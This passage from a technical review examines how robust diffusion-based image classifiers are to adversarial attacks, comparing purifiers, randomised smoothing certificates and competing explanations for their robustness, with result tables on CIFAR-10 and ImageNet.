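Wesego and Rooshenas's main example is CLIPure, a defence by Zhang and colleagues. It encodes an image with CLIP, adjusts the encoding to raise its likelihood, and then classifies the image by comparing the encoding with the class names. One version estimates the likelihood with a diffusion model, and the other uses the encoding's similarity to the text "a photo of a." Zhang and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 88.0% and 91.1% for the two versions on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Both fell to 0.0% when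 Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing derivatives. CLIPure adjusts the encoding rather than the pixels, so the attacker can also exploit the encoder, and RDC's accuracy wouldn't necessarily fall as far.

Wesego and Rooshenas also propose a purifier, TARO, which adjusts the image in up to 20 steps. Each step combines denoised images from two or three noise levels, using high levels for the overall structure and lower ones to restore detail. The table compares the two-level version with other purifiers, each placed in front of the same ordinary network. ScoreOpt comes from *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization* (2023) and also lowers a diffusion-based loss. AAOpt adds a network trained to recognise adversarial perturbations, and the last row combines it with TARO. The first two attacks use the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and the third presumably does too.

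| Purifier | BPDA | PGD, approximate gradients | AutoAttack, full gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreOpt | 81.36 | 64.96 | 74.22 |
| AAOpt | 91.36 | 85.12 | 85.54 |
| TARO | 88.90 | 88.27 | 71.09 |
| TARO with AAOpt | 92.49 | 86.91 | 87.50 |

With full gradients, TARO's accuracy falls by about 17 points, to below ScoreOpt's. This test used only 128 images, so TARO's accuracy has a standard error of four points and may not actually be lower than ScoreOpt's. ScoreOpt's accuracy rises by nine points under the supposedly stricter attack, so full gradients alone don't guarantee a strong attack. Wesego and Rooshenas also used different purifier settings for BPDA and PGD, although a real defender wouldn't know which attack to expect.

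Some purifiers of this kind may still be robust. The two that use AAOpt kept more than 85% under the full-gradient attack. But they rely on a network trained on adversarial examples, so they lose RDC's main attraction, which is that it needs no training on attacks.

### One random noise level or the average over all

Chen and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the gradient at each maximisation step. The published version uses one random noise level per step. The alternative averages over all noise levels, which takes far more computation but estimates the gradient of the likelihood bound more accurately. Both diffusion classifiers in the table use the ordinary diffusion network.

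| Noise levels per step | Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ at 8/255 | ℓ2 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | Ordinary network | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 |
| Average over all | Ordinary network | 95.04 | 2.34 | 12.5 |
| One at random | Diffusion classifier | 88.18 | 80.07 | 84.76 |
| Average over all | Diffusion classifier | 93.16 | 73.24 | 80.27 |

The more accurate gradient gives the ordinary network almost no protection, and only 12 of 512 images are still classified correctly under the ℓ∞ attack. If a higher likelihood protected this network, averaging should have worked at least as well as a single random level. The randomness must therefore matter, either to the defence or to the attack.

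Chen and colleagues believe that using random levels helps the defence by smoothing the classifier. Let $f$ be the classifier's output and $d$ the random adjustment. With random levels, the expected output is $\mathbb{E}[f(x+d)]$, an average over many nearby images, whereas with averaged levels it is close to $f(x+\mathbb{E}[d])$, the output for a single image. If the images that fool the network lie in small, scattered pockets, a random adjustment will usually move the input out of them.

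The rival explanation is that the randomness only hinders the attack. There may be permitted changes that fool the network for most noise levels, but noisy or inaccurate gradients keep the attack from finding them. Chen and colleagues measured gradients roughly 40 times as random with this adjustment in front of an ordinary network as with the plain diffusion classifier. They reject this explanation because they averaged gradients over 100 draws, but averaging can't correct any systematic error from BPDA.

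Wang and colleagues' results support the rival explanation for at least part of the 71.68% accuracy. Using better gradients, they lowered accuracy to 40.55% at half the perturbation limit, so BPDA had missed many adversarial examples. Smoothing could explain the remaining 40.55%, or a stronger attack might lower it further.

With the diffusion classifier, however, the adjustment raises ℓ∞ accuracy from 35.94% to 73.24%. Random noise levels cannot explain this gain, because averaging over all levels removes most of the randomness. Chen and colleagues suggest that the step works better here because it moves images to where the diffusion model, not an ordinary network, assigns a high likelihood. The same BPDA attack defeated the averaged step in front of the ordinary network, so it can work through the adjustment. But an ordinary network is so fragile that even poor gradients may be enough to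 defeat it. The 73.24% accuracy is the best evidence that raising the likelihood itself helps, but it still needs a test with exact gradients.

### An experiment that would decide

The most obvious test is to fix the random draws and tell the attacker what they are. Researchers have tried this on DiffPure-style purifiers, with conflicting results. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), a purifier whose only randomness was the noise added at the start lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), DiffPure kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, compared with 88% for the random version. Alternating between three patterns restored the full 88%. That 88% is nearly twice what later evaluations found at a perturbation limit of 8/255, so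 the attack was probably weak or the limit smaller.

Fixing a single draw removes both the smoothing and the obstacle to the attack, so accuracy should fall under either explanation. The drop to 16.8% in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* may be ambiguous for the same reason.

A better experiment would keep the smoothing and remove only the randomness:

1. Draw 100 sets of noise levels and noise arrays, each with enough for all five maximisation steps, and keep them fixed.
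2. For every image, run the adjustment once with each set and average the classifier's 100 outputs.
3. Give the attacker all 100 sets and compute exact gradients of the averaged output.
4. Test the attacked images again with new sets, to check that the result doesn't depend on the original 100.

Robust accuracy should stay near 70% with the ordinary network if smoothing explains it, but fall towards the averaged step's 2.34% if the randomness was only hindering the attack. Repeating the test with 1, 3 and 10 sets would show how much smoothing the defence needs.

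The experiment is feasible with the ordinary network because one adjusted prediction takes only 0.10 seconds on a consumer graphics card. If computing gradients takes four times as long as a prediction, an attack with 100 steps on 64 images would take about three days. RDC would take much longer, since each of the 100 outputs would also need a full run of the diffusion classifier.

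## What can be proved about their robustness

A stronger attack could lower any of the robust accuracies measured so far. A certificate proves that no change within a certain distance of an image can alter the predicted label, so no future attack within that distance can succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, present certificates as a way out of the "cat-and-mouse game" between attacks and defences.

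A certificate covers only the changes specified in its proof. For example, a proof that limits the Euclidean length of a change does not guarantee that the classifier will withstand a slight warping of the photograph. Most certificates are also conservative, so an image can fail to be certified even when no permitted change would alter its classification. Finally, a certificate applies only to the exact classifier in the proof. This limit matters most here because the diffusion classifiers with the best certificates are not the ones tested under attack in earlier sections.

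A classifier can certify a wrong prediction too, so certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that it both labels correctly and certifies to a distance of at least $r$.

### How fast the class probabilities can change

A function is $L$-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance $r$ changes its output by at most $Lr$. Suppose every class probability is $L$-Lipschitz, the top class has probability $p_A$, and the runner-up has probability $p_B$. Moving the input by $r$ lowers the top class's probability by at most $Lr$ and raises the runner-up's by at most $Lr$, so the label cannot change while $r$ is below $(p_A-p_B)/(2L)$.

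According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention is Lipschitz. But it is hard to find a Lipschitz constant small enough to be useful.

In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen and colleagues derive such a constant for the plain diffusion classifier. Let $D$ be the number of values in the image, $T$ the number of noise levels, and $w_t$ the weight of the image error at level $\sigma_t$. For any change $\delta$, the probability of each class changes by at most

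$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}+\frac{2}{\sqrt D}\right)\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{w_t}{\sigma_t}\;\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The proof has to deal with the fact that the gradient of a neural network can be arbitrarily large. It avoids that gradient by using the noise:

1. The denoising error at one noise level is an average over all noisy versions of the image. Moving the image slightly shifts the Gaussian cloud of noisy versions, and a Gaussian density changes smoothly however erratic the network is.
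2. This shift contributes $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\,\|\hat x-x\|^2]/\sigma$ to the gradient of the error. All image values lie between 0 and 1, and clipping keeps the network's outputs in the same range, so the squared error is at most $D$. The contribution then has a length of at most $D\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$.
3. Moving the image also moves the target of the comparison, which adds at most $2\sqrt D/\sigma$.
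4. Adding up the weighted levels, dividing by $DT$ and passing the result through the softmax function gives the bound.

The published constants are not exact. The $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ is twice as large as necessary, which makes the bound safer. But the softmax factor should be $1/2$, not $1/(2\sqrt2)$, because the errors of two classes can change in opposite directions. The division by $\sigma$ in step 3 applies only to noise errors, and for image errors the term is $2\sqrt D$. With all three corrections, the bound for a CIFAR-10 image is smaller than the published one at noise levels below about 5. The published result is therefore safe unless very high noise levels get most of the weight.

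The certified radius that follows from the theorem is

$$R=\frac{\sqrt2\,T\,(p_A-p_B)}{\left(\sqrt{2/\pi}+2/\sqrt D\right)\sum_t w_t/\sigma_t}.$$

Chen and colleagues calculate that the radius would be only about 0.39 even if $p_A$ were 1 and $p_B$ were 0. The theorem therefore cannot certify any image at the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

The radii for real images are smaller still, and they depend heavily on the weights. With the classifier's normal weights, the average radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.0002. Equal weights raised it to 0.009 but reduced clean accuracy from 94.92% to 85.76%. Ignoring all noise levels up to 0.5 raised the radius to 0.156, so this figure, which the paper's main text quotes, describes a modified classifier. Ignoring low noise levels increases the radius because the bound contains $w_t/\sigma_t$, which is largest at those levels. It also forces the classifier to use only very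 noisy images, which Chen and colleagues suspect lowers its actual robustness.

The bound may be very loose. Chen and colleagues searched for the steepest gradient of the class probabilities on CIFAR-10 and found none above 0.02, whereas a ceiling of 0.39 corresponds to a constant of about 1.3. But a search can miss the steepest point, just as an attack can miss an adversarial example.

### What dividing by the image size contributes

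Chen and colleagues call their constant "small and independent of the dimension" and take this as a sign of inherent robustness. The independence comes from dividing the errors by $D$. Without that division, the gradient of the error at one noise level can be as large as

$$\frac1\sigma\left(D\sqrt{\frac2\pi}+2\sqrt D\right),$$

which grows roughly in proportion to the number of values in the image.

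The division doesn't make the classifier more robust, because it shrinks the gap between the classes by the same factor. Suppose that at $\sigma=0.5$ the squared errors for the correct label and the best wrong one differ by 10 on a CIFAR-10 image. The undivided gradient bound is 5,124, so the certified radius is $10/(2\times5{,}124)$, or about 0.001. Dividing by 3,072 reduces the gap to 0.0033 and the bound to 1.67, so the radius is still about 0.001. Chen and colleagues make the same point in their appendix, and they computed their radii from the logits, where the scale cancels.

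The certified radius can therefore depend on the image size even when the constant does not. If the gap were still 10 on a 64 × 64 image, which has four times as many values as a 32 × 32 one, the radius would be only about a quarter as large. The gap has to grow with the image to keep the radius the same.

The ceiling of 0.39 depends on the scale too. Halving all the weights would double the ceiling, but would also bring the class probabilities closer together, so the radius of a typical image would hardly change.

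### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues' method gives much larger radii. It turns any classifier $f$, called the base classifier, into a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ to the image many times, lets $f$ label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If the top label has probability $p_A$ over the noise and the runner-up $p_B$, no change shorter than

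$$R=\frac\sigma2\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability $p$. Most papers use the cautious value $p_B=1-p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker moves the image by $\delta$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it but still overlaps heavily with the old cloud, so many copies keep their label. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst possible base classifier splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. With that classifier, the probability of the top label falls to

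$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Suppose $\sigma=0.25$ and the base classifier labels 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies "ship". A standard confidence bound then gives $p_A \geq 0.9865$, with at most a 0.1% risk of error. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9865)$ is about 2.21, the certified radius is $0.25\times2.21=0.55$. After an attack of length 0.5, the base classifier would still label at least 58% of noisy copies "ship".

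The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so a certificate holds even if that classifier is inaccurate or random. A better base classifier gives larger radii because more of its votes agree. The radius is the largest that anyone could prove from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) explains how this result differs from a constant Lipschitz bound. A constant bound treats the probability as falling at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary, which caps the radius. But a smoothed probability close to 1 can only fall slowly at first, and accounting for this lets the radius grow without limit as $p_A$ approaches 1.

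### Classifying an image that is already noisy

The plain diffusion classifier is a poor base for smoothing because it compares the network's prediction with the classifier's own input. If that input contains noise of strength 0.25, a good denoiser removes this noise too, which adds to the measured error. At low noise levels, the network also receives the wrong level, such as 0.01 for an image that contains noise of strength 0.25.

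Chen and colleagues therefore derive likelihood bounds for noisy images. Write $\sigma_\tau$ for the strength of the smoothing noise and $x_\tau$ for one noisy copy. Both of their adapted classifiers use only noise levels above $\sigma_\tau$. The first, the exact-posterior noised diffusion classifier, works as follows:

1. Add further noise to $x_\tau$ until the total reaches some higher level $\sigma_{t+1}$. Call the result $x_{t+1}$.
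2. Compute where the image would lie on average at the next lower level $\sigma_t$, given both $x_\tau$ and $x_{t+1}$:
$$q=\frac{(\sigma_{t+1}^2-\sigma_t^2)\,x_\tau+(\sigma_t^2-\sigma_\tau^2)\,x_{t+1}}{\sigma_{t+1}^2-\sigma_\tau^2}.$$
3. For each label $y$, compute where the diffusion model expects it to lie, using the denoised image $\hat x_y$ that the network predicts from $x_{t+1}$:
$$p_y=\frac{(\sigma_{t+1}^2-\sigma_t^2)\,\hat x_y+\sigma_t^2\,x_{t+1}}{\sigma_{t+1}^2}.$$
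4. Multiply the squared distance between $q$ and $p_y$ by a weight, and add up the results over all levels above $\sigma_\tau$.
5. Choose the label with the smallest total.

If $\sigma_\tau$ is zero, this reduces to the plain diffusion classifier.

Rearranging the two formulas shows a weakness of this method, which in effect compares $\hat x_y$ with a target that equals the clean image on average but is itself noisy. With smoothing noise of 0.25, the standard deviation of the target's noise rises from 0.29 at a total level of 0.5 to 0.91 at a level of 0.26. This may explain why the levels just above $\sigma_\tau$ reduce accuracy. With the weights of the bound, the classifier labelled 67.5% of noisy CIFAR-10 images correctly, and ignoring all levels up to 1 raised this to 82.8%.

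The second version, the approximated-posterior noised diffusion classifier, replaces the noisy target with a denoised image:

1. Run the network once on $x_\tau$, without a label, to get a denoised image $\hat x$.
2. Add further noise to $x_\tau$ to reach a higher level $\sigma_t$. (The derivation in the appendix adds it to $\hat x$ instead.)
3. Run the network on the result once for each label, and compute the squared distance between each prediction and $\hat x$.
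4. Add up the weighted distances over all levels above $\sigma_\tau$, and choose the label with the smallest total.

This takes only one more network run than before. Chen and colleagues show that the total approximates an average of the likelihood bound over many noisy images that share the same denoised image, so they compare the method to an ensemble. Approximating the exact calculation does not weaken the certificate, because smoothing works with any base classifier.

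### Certified accuracy

The table gives certified accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 radii. The clean accuracies are for the setting used at the radius of 0.25. Chen and colleagues tested their own methods on 512 images and took most of the other figures from earlier papers. Diffusion denoised smoothing uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy of an image, then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. DensePure is a method of the same kind that needs more computation.

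| Base classifier | Clean | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on noisy images | 75.0 | 61.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| MACER, trained to increase the certified radius | 81.0 | 71.0 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Diffusion denoised smoothing | 88.0 | 73.8 | 41.6 | 31.0 |
| DensePure | 87.6 | 76.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| Denoising, then plain diffusion classifier | 87.5 | 68.8 | 41.2 | 25.6 |
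| Exact-posterior version, 100 noise levels | 89.1 | 77.4 | 35.7 | 24.4 |
| Approximated-posterior version, 100 noise levels | 89.5 | 80.7 | 50.8 | 35.2 |
| Approximated-posterior version, 1,000 noise levels | 91.2 | 82.2 | 54.5 | 38.2 |

At a radius of 0.5, the best version reached 70.7% certified accuracy, about six points more than DensePure. This is also higher than the 69.73% accuracy that the most robust ℓ∞-trained network in the earlier paper kept under AutoAttack at the same ℓ2 limit, even though the AutoAttack figure is only an upper bound on that network's robust accuracy.

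The lead over other smoothing methods disappears at a radius of 1.0, where MACER does about equally well. However, the approximated-posterior version was at a disadvantage because it used 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of the usual 100,000. To certify a radius of 0.75 with noise of 0.25, no more than 3 of 10,000 copies can get a different label, compared with about 100 of 100,000.

Diffusion denoised smoothing and DensePure had an advantage in training data, since their ordinary classifiers had used a larger version of ImageNet. The choice of diffusion model seems to matter little. When Chen and colleagues repeated diffusion denoised smoothing with their own diffusion model and a large ordinary classifier, it certified 76.56%, 59.76% and 41.01% at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Their diffusion classifier's lead of 6 to 13 points over these figures must come mainly from how it turns denoised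 images into a label.

Chen and colleagues omit at least one strong method from their comparison tables, *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), although they cite it. *DiffSmooth* first purifies the image with a diffusion model and then smooths the result locally, using classifiers already trained for smoothing.

On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the approximated-posterior classifier has a clear lead at every radius:

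| Base classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACER | 35.7 | 27.1 | 15.6 | 11.3 |
| Consistency training | 36.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 |
| DensePure | 35.4 | 29.3 | 26.0 | 18.6 |
| Approximated-posterior version | 46.3 | 38.3 | 35.2 | 32.8 |

The diffusion classifier used 1,000 noisy copies per image here, a tenth as many as the other methods did. Its clean accuracy was 54.4% at the two smaller radii and 43.5% at the larger ones, which need stronger smoothing noise.

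Chen and colleagues retrained the other classifiers themselves, because no code existed for images of this size, and used default settings meant for larger images. Better settings might narrow the gap. The low resolution also limits all these methods, because larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise and so allow larger radii. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used an ordinary network to certify 49% of full-size ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0.

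### The cost of a certificate

Each noisy copy needs a complete run of the diffusion classifier. Chen and colleagues say that one CIFAR-10 image takes $10^8$ function evaluations with 100 noise levels and $10^9$ with 1,000. But multiplying 10,000 copies by 10 classes and 100 levels gives only $10^7$, so both figures seem ten times too high.

Certification is very slow either way. One plain classification took 9.76 seconds in the earlier paper. If each noisy copy takes as long, certifying one image takes 27 hours, and 512 images would take a single graphics card more than a year and a half. With an ordinary network as the base classifier, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for ten times as many copies. On ImageNet, certifying an image takes over a day even with sift-and-refine. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this computing time makes their method mainly of theoretical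 interest.

Using fewer copies requires less computation but also limits the certified radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, 1,000 copies can certify a radius of at most about 2.5 times the noise level. The limit rises to 3.2 times with 10,000 copies and 3.8 times with 100,000.

### What the certificates do and do not cover

The certified accuracies above are for an adapted classifier that labels thousands of noisy copies of each image and takes the majority vote. They apply to ℓ2 changes, and the chance that the stated radius is wrong is at most 0.1% per image. The plain diffusion classifier has only the much weaker Lipschitz certificate, and RDC has none. RDC's scores under the ℓ∞ limit are therefore still only upper bounds on its true robust accuracy.

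Chen and colleagues recommend the plain classifier in practice because they think it is probably more robust than the certified versions. They argue that it can use slightly noisy images for accuracy and very noisy ones, where the noise drowns out the attack, for robustness. They may be right, but the certificates apply only to the certified versions and cannot prove that the plain classifier is robust.

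An ℓ2 certificate also gives some protection against ℓ∞ attacks. If an attacker can change each of $D$ values by at most $a$, the total change has Euclidean length at most $a\sqrt D$, so with a certified radius $R$, no attack with $a$ below $R/\sqrt D$ can succeed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 values, and $\sqrt{3072}$ is 55.4, so a radius of 0.5 protects against changes of less than 0.009 per value, or 2.3 brightness steps out of 255.

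| Certified ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ limit | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2/255 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 70.7 |
| 0.75 | 3.5/255 | 54.5 |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 38.2 |

A certificate would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to cover all ℓ∞ changes up to the standard limit of 8/255. Chen and colleagues report no results beyond a radius of 1.0, where accuracy is already below 40%. The conversion is conservative, because a classifier may resist many ℓ∞ changes whose ℓ2 length exceeds its certified radius. But these certificates don't resolve the dispute about RDC at 8/255, where it is most serious.

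An attacker who cannot force a smoothed classifier to give a wrong label can often still prevent it from giving any label. In everyday use, the classifier would take far fewer noisy copies of an image than a certificate needs, and would decline to answer when the vote among them is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie.

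### Certificates since 2024

Most newer work with diffusion models uses them to clean the noisy copies for an ordinary classifier, not to compare denoising errors between labels. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the cleaned images differ systematically from real photographs because the model misjudges the added noise. They search for the noise that most confuses the classifier after denoising, and train the classifier on the resulting images. They report the best certified ℓ2 accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, theirs requires training.

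Two other methods adapt the smoothing to the image. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) treat guided denoising as a long series of noisy steps, each revealing a limited amount about the input. Limiting the total revealed gives a certificate for the whole process, and they report higher clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the amount of noise vary between images and still uses a diffusion model as its denoiser.

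Other groups have concentrated on reducing computation. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports better results than classical smoothing with a fraction of the computation of diffusion-based methods. *RRISE* (2026) trains a network to predict the outcome of the vote directly, then calibrates its predictions to give radii that hold with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) certifies CIFAR-10 images on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. Networks designed to have a known Lipschitz constant need even less computation because, according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, each certificate takes only one forward pass.

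The classifier in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) may be the most similar to a certified diffusion classifier. It also applies Bayes' rule to a model of each class, but it describes an encoder's features with Gaussian distributions. This makes the calculation far simpler than with denoising errors, but the classifier models only the features, not the images themselves.

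## Which explanation the comparisons support

A plain diffusion classifier keeps 76.95% accuracy under the standard ℓ2 attack without any training on attacks. There are three possible explanations. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to accurate scores, because irrelevant changes cancel between the classes if the model has learned how each class's density changes around an image. Another possibility is that averaging over Gaussian noise smooths the classifier's output, whatever the network has learned. Or the noise may interfere with the attack, so that it fails to find adversarial examples that do exist.

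A high score under attack fits all three explanations, so we can't use it to choose between them. Comparisons that change only one factor are more useful. The table shows the results we would expect from each explanation alone.

| Source of robustness | Exact likelihoods, no Gaussian noise added to the image | Same noise averaging, network trained with cross-entropy | Noise fixed and known to the attacker |
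|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores | Robust | Not robust | Robust |
| Averaging over noise | Not robust | Robust | Robust, if the average covers many draws |
| Randomness that hinders attacks | Not robust | Robust | Not robust |
| Measured robust accuracy | 0% | 0% | Tested on purifiers only |

No explanation in the table predicts both zeros. Accurate scores and noise averaging together would, if a classifier needs both.

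### Exact likelihoods from a score model

Two years before the first diffusion classifiers, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, classified CIFAR-10 images with a class-conditional score network. The network learns by denoising, as in a diffusion classifier, but they used it to compute likelihoods in another way:

1. Start from the image itself, without adding Gaussian noise.
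2. For one label, follow a differential equation that carries the image smoothly to a point $x_T$ in a simple Gaussian distribution. The score network sets the direction at every moment.
3. Along the way, keep track of how much a tiny volume around the image expands or shrinks.
4. Combine this with the density at the end point to get the log-likelihood.
5. Repeat for every label, and choose the one with the highest likelihood.

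If $f_y$ is the velocity along the path for label $y$, the log-likelihood is

$$\log p(x\mid y) = \log p_T(x_T) + \int_0^T \nabla\cdot f_y(x_t,t)\,dt.$$

Apart from numerical error, this is the model's actual likelihood rather than a lower bound. The calculation is not completely deterministic because it uses random vectors to estimate the volume change and adds noise of about one brightness step to the pixels.

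The classifier reached 95.04% clean accuracy, slightly more than Chen and colleagues' plain diffusion classifier. Under PGD it misclassified all 216 test images, both at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and at the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. If the test images are representative, its true robust accuracy is below 1.4% with 95% confidence. Chen and colleagues' table lists the same three figures, probably quoted from Zimmermann and colleagues rather than measured again. It also lists 0% accuracy under the spatial attack StAdv, which Zimmermann and colleagues did not try.

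A weak attack can produce a high robust accuracy, but it cannot explain this result. Zimmermann and colleagues also checked their gradients against numerical estimates. Their sample was small because one forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a data-centre graphics card.

The result rules out the claim that a good density model with high clean accuracy must be robust. It also rules out one explanation for earlier failures, which is that the models had not learned that blends of two photographs are unusual. Fetaya and colleagues had found that their flow model gave blends of two CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than the photographs themselves. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with 500 pairs of images, their model gave the blends a lower likelihood on average, but it still had no resistance to adversarial attack.

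They suggest two other reasons. Euclidean distance may be a useful measure of similarity for handwritten digits but not for photographs, and a robust generative classifier may need to describe the image with far fewer numbers than the image contains. Neither can be the full explanation, because both apply equally to the plain diffusion classifier. It compares squared Euclidean errors and works with all 3,072 numbers in the image, yet it keeps most of its accuracy under the ℓ2 attack.

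It is less clear whether the result counts against *accurate scores*. The model needed 3.11 bits per colour value to describe an image, compared with 2.49 for the best generative model at the time. That difference comes to about 1,900 bits per image, so the scores could still contain substantial errors. An advocate of this explanation can always reply that the scores were not accurate enough. But then we can't use likelihood or clean accuracy to judge when scores are accurate enough, which makes the explanation hard to test.

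Besides their use of noise, the two classifiers differ in their networks and training objectives, and different groups attacked them with different methods. A cleaner experiment would compute exact likelihoods with the network from Chen and colleagues' diffusion classifier and attack both versions on the same images. If the exact likelihoods still gave 0%, the difference would have to come from how the classifier uses the network.

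This is plausible because the volume change in the formula is a derivative of the network's output. Training controls the output directly but its derivatives only indirectly, so small changes to the image could change them greatly. A denoising error depends only on the output, which is also averaged over the noise.

Flow models, which compute exact likelihoods in a similar way, have a related weakness. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) reports that small adversarial changes to an image can strongly affect the likelihood these models assign it. Adversarial training helped, but it lowered the likelihood of unaltered images unless some were included in the training. This is only indirect evidence about classifiers, since a change that lowers the likelihood equally under every label does not change the prediction.

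### The same procedure with a different training loss

Chen and colleagues' multi-head network trained with cross-entropy provides the opposite comparison, keeping the noise and changing what the network learns. Training rewards the network only for making a smaller error under the correct label than under the others.

This network reached 91.79% accuracy on the training images and 82.48% on the test images, but its robust accuracy was 0%. Chen and colleagues do not give the perturbation limit or the number of images for this test. Still, the result confirms that random noise alone does not stop their attack.

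The control also shows that averaging over noise is not enough by itself. This does not contradict the Lipschitz theorem for diffusion classifiers, because the theorem cannot certify any image at the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, however good the network is.

One possible reason averaging fails here but works in randomised smoothing is that each noisy copy there has one vote, while a denoising error can be arbitrarily large. A network trained only to separate the classes could produce very large differences in error between classes at a few low noise levels, where the noise hides almost nothing from an attacker, and these would outweigh the differences at higher levels. Training on denoising discourages this because it penalises large errors under the correct label. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, though measuring the errors at each noise level would be easy.

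Chen and colleagues hypothesize that a network has to find robust features in order to denoise, but doesn't need them if it only has to classify. The cross-entropy network could no longer denoise. Its average denoising error was around 10, and the images it generated looked like noise. If that figure is the squared error per value, always predicting zero would have given an error of about 1, because the added noise has a variance of 1.

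So the control supports explanations that involve learning to denoise, but "accurate scores" and "robust features" could both describe what the network learns. The comparison is also limited because the cross-entropy network overfitted its training images, which could have made it more fragile. The published robust accuracies for its natural counterpart, the distilled multi-head network, were all measured with likelihood maximisation applied first. A fair comparison would attack both networks without that step.

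### How blurring could remove a weakness

As a hypothetical example, suppose that real images vary along one direction in image space with a standard deviation of only 0.01, and that both classes have the same mean along it. Suppose also that the model has learned class means that differ by 0.001 in that direction.

For two normal distributions with standard deviation $s$ and means that differ by $\Delta$, the weight of that direction in the log-odds is $\Delta/s^2$. The tiny error therefore produces a weight of $0.001/0.01^2 = 10$. Blurring both distributions with Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ changes the weight to

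$$\frac{\Delta}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, the weight on the thin direction falls to about 0.1. In the earlier two-class example, with means at −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the informative number has a weight of 8, which the same blurring lowers only to 7.7. Noise removes the error because its direction is thin, but barely affects the real difference because that direction is wide.

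In a second version of that example, 100 thin numbers, each with this error, replace the 100 uninformative ones, and the attacker can change every number by 0.05.

| | Without blurring | Blurred with $\sigma=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the clean input | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Change from the informative number | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Change from the 100 thin numbers | −50 | −0.5 |
| Log-odds after the attack | −49 | 0.7 |

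The unblurred classifier fails completely, although its clean accuracy is 97.4%, against 97.7% for an exact model. The blurred one keeps the right label.

Photographs have many thin directions, because most of their variation is in broad patterns and fine patterns vary much less. Zimmermann and colleagues think this is why their model gave blurred photographs higher likelihoods, even though it classified fewer of them correctly.

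A diffusion classifier does not get this protection automatically. If it weights the denoising errors as in the likelihood bound and sums them over all noise levels, it recovers the unblurred log-odds, including the weight of 10. If the sum leaves out every level below some $\sigma_{\min}$, the weight becomes $\Delta/(s^2+\sigma_{\min}^2)$, exactly as it would if the distributions were blurred with noise of that strength. In the example, 99% of the harmful weight comes from noise levels below 0.1.

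Averaging over noise therefore helps only if low noise levels have less influence than the bound gives them. This can happen because of the choice of weights, or because the network's predictions for different labels hardly differ when there is little noise. But a real network might make larger mistakes at high noise levels, which would cancel some of the benefit.

One experiment fits poorly with this explanation. When Chen and colleagues shortened the list of noise levels, they got similar robust accuracies whether they kept only the least noisy levels or chose levels at even intervals. If robustness came mainly from strong noise, keeping only the least noisy levels should have lowered accuracy much more. But the test used only 100 images, and both shorter lists lost a lot of robustness, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. A better test would remove the low levels and the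 high levels in turn, keeping the number of levels the same.

### When the attacker knows the noise

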